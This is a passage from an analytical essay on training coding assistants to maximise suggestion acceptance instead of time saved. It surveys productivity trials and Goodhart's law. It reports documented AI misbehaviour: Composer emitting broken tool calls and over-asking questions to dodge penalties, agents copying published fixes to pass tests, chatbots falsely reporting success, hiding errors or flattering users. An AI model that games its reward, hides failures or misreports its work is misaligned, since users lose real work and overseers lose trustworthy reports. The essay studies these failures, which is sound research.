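AI tools have improved a great deal since then. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

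Both intervals include zero effect, but METR believes the true savings are probably larger than these estimates. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty by hand. One developer never finished any of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse.

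Timing also became less reliable because developers often worked on something else while waiting for an agent. For these reasons, METR considers the results very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up and is redesigning the study.

These developers may have had some idea of where AI would help. In a separate analysis of the same data, TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated that AI cut time by 6% overall and by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. If these estimates hold up, programmers can partly tell which tasks suit AI even when they overestimate how much time it saves. Their acceptances might similarly indicate which suggestions are better, but would not show whether an average suggestion saves time.

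METR has since tried cheaper methods that don't require anybody to work without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more of the questions. METR could look at public work from two of them and is confident that both overstated the change.

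The other method uses records of agent sessions. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 sessions from seven of its staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimated times were 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff spent with AI, depending on the person. METR regards these figures as a soft upper bound and thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

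### Two answers for the same assistant

Part of the reason is that people choose different tasks when they have AI. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who works eight hours a day. Without AI, the engineer writes four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. The engineer still splits the day equally between the two, and so writes four documents and eight pull requests.

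AI saves the engineer two hours if measured on the old day's work, which would take six hours with AI, and four hours if measured on the new day's work, which would have taken twelve hours without it. Both calculations are correct. Under some simplifying assumptions, the increase in the value of the engineer's work lies between the two. It is more than two hours because the engineer benefits from switching to tasks that now take less time, but less than four because the engineer wouldn't have considered the extra pull requests worth a full hour each.

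The gap widens as AI improves. In METR's example, if a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, productivity rises by 67% measured on the old tasks and by 200% measured on the new ones, while value rises by 124%. The research group Epoch AI treats its estimates of time saved by coding agents as upper bounds for the same reason.

A company that counts accepted code would count all the code for the additional pull requests, so its figures would rise as people take on more new work, even if they only do that work because AI has made it easy.

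The first trial avoided this problem by having developers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI. That makes it a better test of δ, the time saved on a fixed piece of work.

### Satisfaction without much time saved

Programmers can also be satisfied with an assistant that they think saves them little time. In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) surveyed software engineers at the bank BNY Mellon about Copilot. Of the 2,898 who answered at least one of the questions on satisfaction and time saved, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied. Around 60% thought that Copilot saved them less than an hour a week, or under 2.5% of a forty-hour week.

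The correlation between engineers' reported satisfaction and reported time savings was 0.34, so perceived time savings explain about 12% of the variation in satisfaction. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied although they reported saving no more than half an hour a week. More than 100 thought they saved over two hours a week but were neutral or dissatisfied. In interviews, engineers gave other reasons to value an assistant, such as not having to interrupt a colleague with a question.

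This matters for the survey of Copilot users because its productivity score combined statements about satisfaction with statements about speed and concentration. Ziegler and colleagues combined them partly because people's answers to the different kinds of statement were closely related. At BNY Mellon, satisfaction and time were much less closely related. The two surveys used different questions, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but a high score on the Copilot survey could reflect satisfaction more than speed.

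Chen and colleagues also considered using acceptance rates, but could not obtain them reliably for all the engineers. Their survey therefore cannot show whether acceptance would have tracked satisfaction or the time estimates. The engineers made these estimates themselves, so they may be too high or too low.

### How much accepted code survives

Records of what programmers do with accepted code don't depend on anyone's memory. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, tracked accepted autocomplete suggestions to the end of each task. They divided each suggestion into overlapping 20-character pieces and counted how many were in the programmer's final code. Of the 452 accepted suggestions long enough to analyse, programmers discarded 62.2%, kept 13.7% intact and kept parts of the remaining quarter or so.

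Participants accepted 11.3% of the suggestions they saw, so a company that counted acceptances would have recorded about 11 successes for every 100 suggestions shown. If the shorter suggestions fared like the longer ones, only about four of those 11 would have survived at least partly in the final code, and about 1.5 would have survived intact.

Davalos and Zhang's data come from the same RealHumanEval experiment, so they aren't independent evidence that accepted suggestions are often useless. Davalos and Zhang also combine the three autocomplete models, so their figures can't show whether survival tracks time saved better than acceptance does. The experiment's design may also have lowered survival, because its software cut off each suggestion at a random length between 10 and 120 tokens, often in the middle of a statement. Participants complained about having to finish or remove the fragments.

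In everyday work, programmers seem to keep much more of the AI code they accept. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Sahoo and colleagues in which programmers later deleted about 18% of the AI code they had accepted and heavily rewrote another 7%. Counting only the code that survives excludes some false successes, but it doesn't measure how much time each remaining success saved.

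Sergeyuk and colleagues studied two years of editor records from 800 people, half of whom regularly used the JetBrains AI assistant by the end. The number of characters AI users typed each month rose by an average of 587 a month, compared with 75 for non-users. Their monthly deletions, which include undoing a change, rose by 102 a month, compared with 7.6 for non-users. AI users added roughly one deletion for every six extra characters, compared with one for every ten among non-users. The people who adopted AI may have differed in other ways, and the researchers can't tell which deletions involved AI code.

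In their separate survey of 62 professional developers, 82% said AI had made them more productive, while half thought it hadn't changed how often they edited their code. The two groups were different people, so the survey doesn't prove that AI users overlook their own deletions, but it suggests that programmers notice added code more readily than deleted code.

### Agents whose code survives but takes longer

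*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest source of data on agents, with almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects. The developers had installed a tool that records each session and tracks which lines the agent wrote. In the September 2026 release, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote reached a commit. People deleted most of the rest, and agents overwrote about 8% before anyone committed it.

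The figure was 44.3% in the first release in April. Agents may have improved, but the number of projects also more than tripled and the mix of agents changed. The true share is probably lower than 59.4%, because the data leave out sessions where the developer abandoned all of the agent's work. But some code counted as deleted could have returned in another form. When the researchers checked 100 deletions by hand, they found nothing similar in the final commit for 92.

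The same data include a rough measure of time. Baumann and colleagues call a session "vibe coding" if the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines, and "collaborative" if the agent and the person both contributed. A larger share of the agent's code reached a commit in vibe coding (65.0%) than in collaborative sessions (55.9%), but vibe coding took longer, with a median of 10.7 minutes per 100 committed lines compared with 5.5. The median was 7.6 minutes in sessions where the person wrote all the committed code and used the agent only for other help.

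On these figures, rewarding an agent for code that survives would favour the slower way of working. Baumann and colleagues note that people may keep more code in vibe coding because the code suits their needs better or because they check it less carefully. According to an automated scanner, vibe-coded commits introduced about three times as many potential security problems per line as collaborative ones. This is consistent with less careful checking but doesn't prove it.

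The comparison of times has serious weaknesses, however. People chose how to work, so the sessions may have involved different kinds of task. The researchers could reliably match lines to sessions in only about half of the data. They also counted only time during the session, not time spent writing code before or after it, which probably makes the sessions with only human code look faster than they were. A line of code also isn't a fixed amount of work. An agent that solves a problem in 50 lines instead of 100 would look half as fast if it took the same time.

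### The experiment that is still missing

No published study has trained two versions of the same coding assistant, one to maximise acceptance and the other to save time, and compared how long people take with each. Cursor trained a model on acceptance and reported its acceptance rate. RealHumanEval measured time, but its models differed in size and training, and the experiment didn't train them for either objective. METR compared people working with and without AI, so its trials can't show whether one kind of assistant is better than another.

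A direct test would train one copy of a model to maximize acceptance and another to maximize time saved. Researchers would randomly assign programmers to one version, time them on tasks defined in advance, and record acceptance. If both groups took equally long, acceptance would be a good enough objective for practical purposes, even if it were a poor guide to whether many individual suggestions save time. If the group with the acceptance-trained version took longer, the difference would measure the time lost by training for acceptance instead of time saved.

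Such a study would avoid the problem that damaged METR's second trial, because everyone would have an AI assistant and nobody would need to turn down work to avoid doing it by hand. But it would need many participants to detect a small difference. In RealHumanEval, the average time per task was 358 seconds, with a standard deviation of 153. If times varied as much here, researchers would need about 900 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 seconds per task, or about 100 per group for a difference of 60 seconds.

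A company with millions of users could easily recruit that many. Training the second version would be harder because it needs an estimate of the time each suggestion saves, and a disappointing result might mean only that the estimate was poor.

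## Which kinds of Goodhart failure the gap produces

Until somebody runs that experiment, nobody can say how much time programmers lose when a company trains its assistant for acceptance. But we can work out how such a loss would arise, and whether it would grow as training becomes more powerful. The answer depends on which Goodhart mechanism is at work. Some only make the benefit smaller than expected, while others can turn it into a loss.

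*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms of Goodhart failure. It builds on Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which uses the example of height as a proxy for basketball skill. The right-hand column applies the mechanisms to suggestion acceptance.

| Variant | Height as a proxy | Acceptance as a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The tallest candidate is probably not the best player | The suggestion most likely to be accepted is probably not the one that saves most time |
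| Extremal | The tallest person on record needed leg braces to walk | Suggestions that are almost certain to be accepted may be too short to be worth reading |
| Causal | Practising basketball doesn't make anyone taller | Cutting a suggestion in two adds an acceptance but saves no time |
| Adversarial | Players lie about their height | The model learns to avoid situations that could lower its reward |

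### The highest score is partly luck

Suppose a suggestion's acceptance score reflects its usefulness plus some random error. The highest-scoring suggestion is probably more useful than most, but its error was probably also favourable, so its usefulness is less exceptional than its score. This is regressional Goodhart, and Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid it.

If scores and time saved together follow a normal distribution, the size of the effect depends only on the correlation between them, r. A suggestion that scores two standard deviations above average will, on average, be 2 × r standard deviations above average in time saved. The best of 100 random suggestions scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If r is 0.5, choosing it gains about 1.25 standard deviations of time saved, half of what a perfect measure would gain. Choosing the best of 1,000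 raises the score to about 3.2 standard deviations above average and the time saved to about 1.6.

Selecting harder therefore keeps helping, though less than the scores indicate. Garrabrant calls this the most benign of the four variants because the option with the highest score is still the best choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, calls it the easiest to beat. Anyone who knows how the proxy relates to the goal can use Bayes' rule to calculate the expected benefit. This calculation corrects the company's estimate of the benefit but doesn't change which suggestion the company should show.

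The time a suggestion saves is P × (W − E) − V, where P is the chance of acceptance, W is the time to write the code by hand, E is editing time and V is checking time. If W, E and V vary between suggestions but are unrelated to P, the suggestion with the highest P saves the most time on average, and acceptance has only random error as a measure of time saved. In practice they are related, because short suggestions tend to be both easier to accept and quicker to write by hand. The error is then partly systematic, and selecting harder for acceptance can reduce the time saved.

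Ziegler and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 in the survey of Copilot users by comparing people, but r has to compare suggestions. The figure therefore doesn't show that programmers get about a quarter of the benefit that acceptance scores imply. Suppose beginners accept 40% of suggestions and find Copilot very useful, while experts accept 15% and find it less useful. The correlation across people is positive. But if both groups accept word endings most readily, and these save no time, the correlation across suggestions could be zero or negative.

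The survey also didn't time anyone's work, and some of the variation in acceptance was unrelated to the suggestions themselves. Users in the United States accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours and 23.5% at weekends, and people tended to accept more at the times they usually programmed.

The formula for r also depends on errors being normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a model in which the proxy equals the goal plus an error. Normal errors produce only a weak version of Goodhart's law. But if very large errors are common enough relative to very large goal values, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the options with the highest proxy scores.

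The probability that a suggestion is accepted can't exceed 100%, which limits how much it can overstate the suggestion's merits, but a count of accepted characters has no upper limit. A single keypress might accept hundreds of lines of repetitive code and add more to the count than a week of useful short suggestions, so the count is probably more vulnerable to the strong version of Goodhart's law.

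### Beyond the usual range of suggestions

A company learns how acceptance relates to usefulness from suggestions its assistant has already shown. Extremal Goodhart can occur when training leads the assistant to produce suggestions that were rare in that data, because the relationship may be different for them.

Suppose a programmer types one token per second and needs to write 60 tokens. Each suggested token has an independent 97% chance of being right, and the programmer accepts a suggestion only if all of it is right. Checking a suggestion takes 1 second for the interruption plus 0.1 seconds per token. The assistant can offer the code all at once or in pieces, and the programmer writes any rejected piece by hand.

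| Tokens per suggestion | Acceptance rate | Total time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16% | 2.6 s |
| 20 | 54% | 23.6 s |
| 6 | 83% | 34.0 s |
| 2 | 94% | 20.5 s |
| 1 | 97% | −7.8 s |

A company whose assistant had only offered suggestions of six or more tokens would see acceptance and time saved rise together. If it then trained the assistant for even higher acceptance, it would lose all the time savings while acceptance kept rising.

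Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen, and short suggestions can involve both. First, a predictor may be inaccurate for unfamiliar cases, as it may have been in the experiment where a model trained on Copilot's log gave high scores to fragments of correct solutions. Second, the relationship between acceptance and time saved may change, as it does in the table. The acceptance rates there are exactly right, but each interruption takes a fixed amount of time, which matters little for a 20-token suggestion and a great deal for a one-token suggestion. More acceptance data would correct the inaccurate predictor but wouldn't help with the changed relationship.

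Garrabrant also describes how a limit on what is possible can produce this failure. In his example, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but when options are plotted by the two values, every possible option lies inside a circle. Choosing the option with the highest proxy value from a small set improves both. Choosing it from an enormous set selects a point at the edge of the circle, where the proxy is at its maximum and the goal is only average. Acceptance cannot exceed 100%, and the suggestions closest to that limit are mostly text that the programmer was about to type anyway.

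### Changes that raise acceptance and nothing else

In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Ziegler and colleagues mention a developer whose faulty Tab key accidentally accepts 80% of suggestions, which probably doesn't make the developer more productive. In a more realistic case they describe, an assistant cuts each suggestion in half and offers the halves one after the other.

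Suppose programmers accept 30 of 100 suggestions. The assistant then starts splitting each suggestion in two, showing the second half only after the programmer accepts the first. If programmers reject the first half of the same 70 suggestions and accept both halves of the other 30, they accept 60 of 130 suggestions. The acceptance rate rises from 30% to 46%, although the same code enters the file and programmers have 30 more suggestions to check. Ziegler and colleagues therefore don't recommend acceptance rate as the only measure of quality, particularly when a company changes how the assistant operates.

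A randomised A/B test protects against some causal mistakes. If a company compared a new version released on a Saturday with the old version on Friday, acceptance might rise because people accept more at weekends. Running both versions on the same days removes that difference. But an A/B test wouldn't expose the halved suggestions, because the new version really does cause more acceptances. The mistake is to assume that time saved has risen too.

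Training can find such changes without an engineer proposing them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a model that scores answers may learn to favour length, and selecting by its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. Neat formatting and sensible variable names may be a similar case in code. Careful programmers tend to write code that is neat and works, but a model can easily learn to write neat code whether or not it works.

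### What acceptance leaves out

These mechanisms explain why a proxy stops being useful. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when optimising a proxy will eventually leave people worse off than before. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world but gives a machine a reward that covers only some of them. The attributes compete for shared resources, so the machine can eventually increase one only by reducing another.

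Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute.

This isn't necessarily a disaster, because the lowest possible value may be tolerable. A second theorem gives two conditions under which the person's overall welfare eventually falls below any level chosen in advance, whatever algorithm the machine uses. The first condition is, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to bring welfare below the chosen level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that selects content to increase advertising revenue and the quality of engagement,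 but ignores the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total welfare rises at first, levels off and then falls.

A reward for acceptance doesn't measure checking time or later repairs directly, but it partly reflects both, because programmers reject many suggestions that would take too long to check or repair. The entirely omitted attributes are checking that happens after the programmer presses Tab and the repair of faults they hadn't noticed.

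Checking time also fits the second condition poorly, because programmers who find suggestions tiresome can limit the loss by ignoring them or switching the assistant off. Hidden faults fit much better, since one security hole could cost a company more than years of saved typing are worth.

The assumption of shared resources is harder to apply because a better model can raise acceptance and reduce repairs at the same time, and coding models have improved a great deal in this way. The trade-off begins only when the easy improvements run out, and the theorem can't be used to predict when that will happen. It is best read as a reason to expect hidden faults to get worse eventually if a company keeps training for acceptance alone, not as evidence that they are getting worse now.

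Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people can avoid the loss by changing the reward as they go. The reward must always cover the attributes they currently care about most, the machine must not waste resources, and it must change the world slowly enough for people to respond. The person in the model can see every attribute, including those the reward omits, but a company can't see a fault that nobody has found.

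### Two ways Composer avoided a bad score

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party whose goal differs from that of whoever chose the measure. One version is the cobra effect, which Manheim and Garrabrant name after a story about colonial India. British authorities supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. A model in training can act like the breeders without any hostile intent, because training reinforces whatever behaviour earns more reward.

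In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set aside Goodhart failures in which a model manipulates its reward, because the models it studied weren't capable enough to do so. Cursor has since reported two cases from a product in daily use. When it began training its coding agent, Composer, on live responses from users, the model learned to avoid negative rewards without doing better work.

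The first case involved tool calls, which Composer uses to read files or run commands. Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to emit a broken call on tasks where it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward. Suppose the reward was 1 for success and −1 for failure. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt would have an expected reward of −0.6, while a broken tool call would count as zero.

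Cursor's Tab model shows nothing when acceptance is unlikely, for much the same reason. A programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing, but one who has given an agent a task is waiting for a result. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken tool calls in the training data as negative examples.

In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, the editing rate would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward to stabilise the rate.

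Composer's reward encouraged too many questions, while a reward for acceptance doesn't reward asking them at all. Both problems arise because every question is given the same value, rather than one based on an estimate of how much time it would save the particular user.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, live training increased the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the time users waited for a response fell by 10.3%. The first two gains are small, and Cursor gives no margins of error. Those two measures also resemble the behaviour that the reward was based on, so they are stronger evidence that the training worked than that users benefited. The shorter wait is more direct evidence of time saved.

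Excessive questions would improve the first measure. Suppose users keep 90% of an agent's edits on 60 safe tasks and 50% on 40 risky ones, for an overall rate of 74%. If the agent asks questions instead of attempting the risky tasks, the share kept rises to 90%, but the agent attempts 40 fewer tasks. The published test results don't include the editing rate, so they can't rule this out.

### Do real users make cheating harder?

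Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, because flaws can arise in how the company collects data, converts it into a signal or calculates the reward. But they argue that exploits are also harder to get away with. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get something done, so each attempted exploit becomes in effect a "bug report".

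There is some support for this. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, research lead on Composer 2, said that a model can sometimes tell when it is in a fake environment and will try tricks to get a better reward there. Training on real work removes the difference between the training environment and the real one. Users are also bound to notice an agent that keeps asking questions or fails to run a command.

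But a user who notices a fault doesn't necessarily correct the reward. The reward was encouraging Composer to ask too many questions even though real people were receiving them. The problem showed up in an engineer's chart of how often the agent edited code, a separate measure that the reward didn't include. Jackson and colleagues also write, correctly, that improving the score must improve the model if the reward truly captures what users want, but whether it does is in dispute.

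Simulated training can also reveal flaws in the training environments. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a large language model, describes coding agents that passed tests by finding a published fix instead of working out their own. The developers had another agent search the environments for such flaws, fixed the ones it found, and repeated this until it found no more.

Some loopholes appear only once a model is good enough to find them. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) therefore repaired environments during training whenever the model exploited them. They left the reward for the original exploit unchanged so that the model had no incentive to hide what it was doing. This reduced the cumulative rate of exploitation from 36.9% to 0.06%, and the share of unfamiliar problems the model could solve within eight attempts rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. The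 method requires a test environment that developers can inspect and repair, and they can't repair a user's inability to see a fault.

Cursor's argument is weakest for such hidden faults. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If the user is satisfied with the code and a bug appears a week later, the edit has already earned its reward. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete result. That should expose parts that don't fit together, but a user who sees only the finished work may examine each line less closely.

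Users' checking habits can also give a company an incentive to make its model sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) analyses a company that wants its model to look as reliable as advertised to users who don't know how reliable it is in their field. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than others, every optimal policy for the company tells users what they already believe in at least some cases. A coding assistant might similarly do better by suggesting familiar-looking code than a correct but unusual solution that makes the programmer stop and check. This is an analogy, because the result is a theorem about answers to questions and the paper doesn't test it on programmers.

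### Feedback from people who can be misled

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the people judging a model see only part of what it did. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, and training makes the model produce more of the kind they prefer. If they can't see everything, the model learns to do what looks best to them.

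In one of their examples, an agent installs two pieces of software while the user reads a log of its commands. The agent can add an instruction that hides error messages. If the second installation then fails, the user may assume that the agent never attempted it, and will prefer that log to one that contains an error. Training will therefore teach the agent to hide error messages unless the user is suspicious enough when they are missing.

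Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent looks better by making people overestimate its results. In the opposite problem, overjustification, the agent sacrifices real performance to keep people from underestimating its results. In another of their examples, an installation succeeds without printing anything, and a distrustful user may assume the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to print a long log that the user would rather not read.

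Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these problems must occur if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, the policy that looks best is not one of the truly best policies, and the truly best policy is not among those that look best. The theorem gives no upper or lower bound on the loss. They model people as choosing sensibly given their beliefs, with some random error, and expect real judgements to cause problems at least as bad.

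Their results apply more directly to agents than to inline completion. An agent may run dozens of commands that the user never reads, and could report that the tests passed without mentioning that it had disabled one. A half-line suggestion has no hidden actions, because all the code is on the screen. The programmer may still not realize that the code will, for example, fail on an empty list, but this is due to a lack of time or understanding, and the programmer can find out by testing the code.

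The best evidence that people can be misled about code comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). After a model was trained on human feedback, evaluators' approval of its programs rose by 14.3%, but the programs were hardly any more likely to be correct. Evaluators misjudged 45.7% of programs, up from 31.3% before training, which is little better than chance. When models trained on a more accurate reward were wrong, they misled people far less often, which suggests that flaws in the reward caused much of the effect. Programmers who have to work with the code afterwards may check it more carefully than evaluators in an experiment, though they also have less time for each suggestion.

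### Training on users' approval

A model often has information about its users that it lacks about paid evaluators. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and received an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to respond badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to discourage the user from making the trip.

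In another setting, only 2% of the simulated users responded well to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from what they said about themselves, and gave most other users appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent these behaviours. Mixing safety examples into the training data helped little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

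Coding agents face an incentive similar to the booking chatbot's whenever a task fails in a way the user can't see. Targeting is also possible in principle. Some programmers accept code without checking it, and their recent behaviour identifies them, so an assistant trained on acceptance could learn to offer them riskier code than it offers careful reviewers. No published study has found this in a coding assistant. Code completion has no close equivalent to the simulated users' emotional vulnerabilities, and code, unlike a private conversation, has to pass tests and colleagues' reviews. The experiment involved no real users, so it mainly shows what training can produce when feedback is flawed in the assumed ways.

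A case with real users came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

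Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery at the time.

Coding companies can make the same mistake. An A/B test that measures whether users are pleased can't detect a model that has learned to please them at the expense of something else, and Cursor's measures of kept edits and complaints partly measure whether users are pleased. Wide release did expose OpenAI's problem within days, though, as Jackson and colleagues' argument would predict for a fault that people can see. Excessive flattery is visible in almost every conversation, whereas a subtle bug in accepted code may affect one user months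 later. OpenAI's diagnosis is tentative because the company changed several things at once and didn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

### Which failures companies have observed

Adversarial Goodhart is the most clearly documented kind. Cursor observed two cases in an agent already in use and traced each to a specific flaw in its reward. These cases involved the agent's broader reward, not acceptance of inline suggestions, and Cursor didn't report how much time users lost to them. GitHub has also reported a completion model that learned to write too many comments.

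The evidence for extremal Goodhart is incomplete. GitHub has acknowledged that optimising for acceptance favoured short suggestions, but nobody has published a case of a coding product passing the point where higher acceptance began to reduce the time saved. Regressional Goodhart must occur, because acceptance and time saved aren't the same thing, but its size is unknown without a value for r across individual suggestions.

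The case for causal Goodhart is mostly theoretical. Ziegler and colleagues' example of halved suggestions is hypothetical. The nearest real example is Al Awad and colleagues' study of delays. Part of the rise in acceptance in that study probably came from how suggestions were counted, though the delays may also have spared programmers some interruptions.

Experiments on short programs support the idea that training can make faults harder for people to notice, but there is no published case in a deployed coding assistant. Few companies have trained agents continuously on live feedback. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, describes current use of user feedback as largely passive, with developers extracting signals from old logs for a later round of training. Users wouldn't report faults they hadn't noticed, so the lack of published cases is only weak evidence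 that such faults are rare.

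## Correcting a reward built on acceptance

Companies have mostly responded to these failures by changing what they measure. GitHub has published the fullest account of doing so for inline completion.

### GitHub's change of target

GitHub realised that optimising Copilot for acceptance could favour short, simple suggestions, and users told the company that this didn't reflect what they needed. GitHub began to optimise for other measures as well, including accepted and retained characters, a measure of how much text from accepted suggestions is still in the file some time later.

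GitHub also trained a new completion model with reinforcement learning, rewarding suggestions that were valid code in the project's style, fitted the surrounding code and reduced manual effort. An early version wrote completions that were too long and had too many comments. GitHub calls this reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted. The team then penalised unnecessary comments.

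GitHub doesn't say which part of the reward caused the problem. Counting characters would encourage long comments, but so would a grader that gives well-explained code higher scores.

When GitHub announced the finished model in October 2025, it reported 20% more accepted and retained characters, a 12% higher acceptance rate and 35% lower latency (the delay before a suggestion appears). It did not publish a result for time saved. If Copilot showed as many suggestions as before, each accepted suggestion left about 7% more text in the file (1.20 divided by 1.12). Some of the improvement may come from speed, since programmers in Microsoft's tests saw and accepted fewer suggestions when the suggestions took longer to appear. Users benefit from a faster assistant, but gains from speed don't show that the new target selects better suggestions.

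### Paying for size and charging for attention

Weighting acceptance by size corrects the bias towards fragments, because a whole function then gets a higher reward than a closing bracket. But it also rewards padding. Suppose a programmer would accept a useful 40-character line 60% of the time, for an expected 24 accepted characters. If the model adds an 80-character comment and acceptance falls to 50%, the expected number rises to 60, even though the programmer has more to read and gets no extra working code.

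A penalty on comments removes that incentive, but the model could still pad its code with needless checks or long-winded logic. The penalty may also discourage useful comments. Rewarding the time needed to write the code would be better than rewarding its length, but somebody would have to estimate that time.

Companies can also subtract an amount from the reward for every suggestion shown, to account for the time spent checking it. In the earlier example of a 12-token line suggested one token at a time, the programmer accepts 11.8 tokens on average. Subtracting one token's worth of typing for each suggestion makes the total slightly negative, which correctly reflects the time lost.

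A fixed deduction for checking time is wrong for many individual suggestions. Suppose a suggestion has a 40% chance of saving 8 seconds and takes 2 seconds to check, so it saves 1.2 seconds on average. An assistant that deducts 4 seconds for checking will hide this suggestion.

If the reward subtracts the time each programmer actually takes before pressing Tab, a suggestion scores higher when the programmer accepts it without reading it. In the study of 21 programmers, people who put off checking did most of it after pressing Tab, so this penalty would have missed most of their checking time. It would also encourage the model to write code that looks as if it needs no checking.

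### Counting what survives

A reward based on acceptance also credits code that programmers accept and promptly delete. Measuring how much of the accepted code remains corrects for this. Microsoft's *Moves ARC telemetry tracking to core*, a change to the source code of its VS Code editor, shows how this works. After a programmer accepts an inline suggestion, the editor tracks the text through later edits and reports several times over the next 15 minutes how many of the original characters remain. It also records whether the programmer has switched to another branch, a separate version of the project, because the text may then have disappeared for unrelated reasons.

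The reward can give partial credit by counting only the characters a programmer keeps, such as 150 of a 200-character suggestion. But a suggestion that gives the programmer the right idea earns nothing if they rewrite it completely, even if it saved them ten minutes.

The larger weakness is that code can survive because nobody has examined it. Comments survive easily, since they can't make a program fail. In Mozannar and colleagues' RealHumanEval experiment, people using autocomplete wrote an average of 0.85 additional comments, while people without AI wrote 0.41. Some of these were probably instructions to the assistant, but models also comment heavily. A reward for retained characters would count any suggested comments that programmers didn't bother to delete.

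Waiting longer to check whether accepted code persists catches more faults but delays training. Fifteen minutes is a practical compromise for inline completion, though it misses bugs that appear a week later. Limited evidence suggests that persistence tracks time saved better than acceptance does.

### Running the code

Tests can find faults that programmers miss. Before releasing a completion model, GitHub inserts the model's suggestions into real projects and measures how often the result builds and passes the project's tests. This can catch plausible code that doesn't work, provided the tests cover the fault.

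Code that passes tests doesn't necessarily save the programmer time. It may be hard to read, use an outdated library or do something the programmer didn't want. GitHub notes that test results don't always match what developers prefer, so it also has a language model grade suggestions for quality, relevance and helpfulness.

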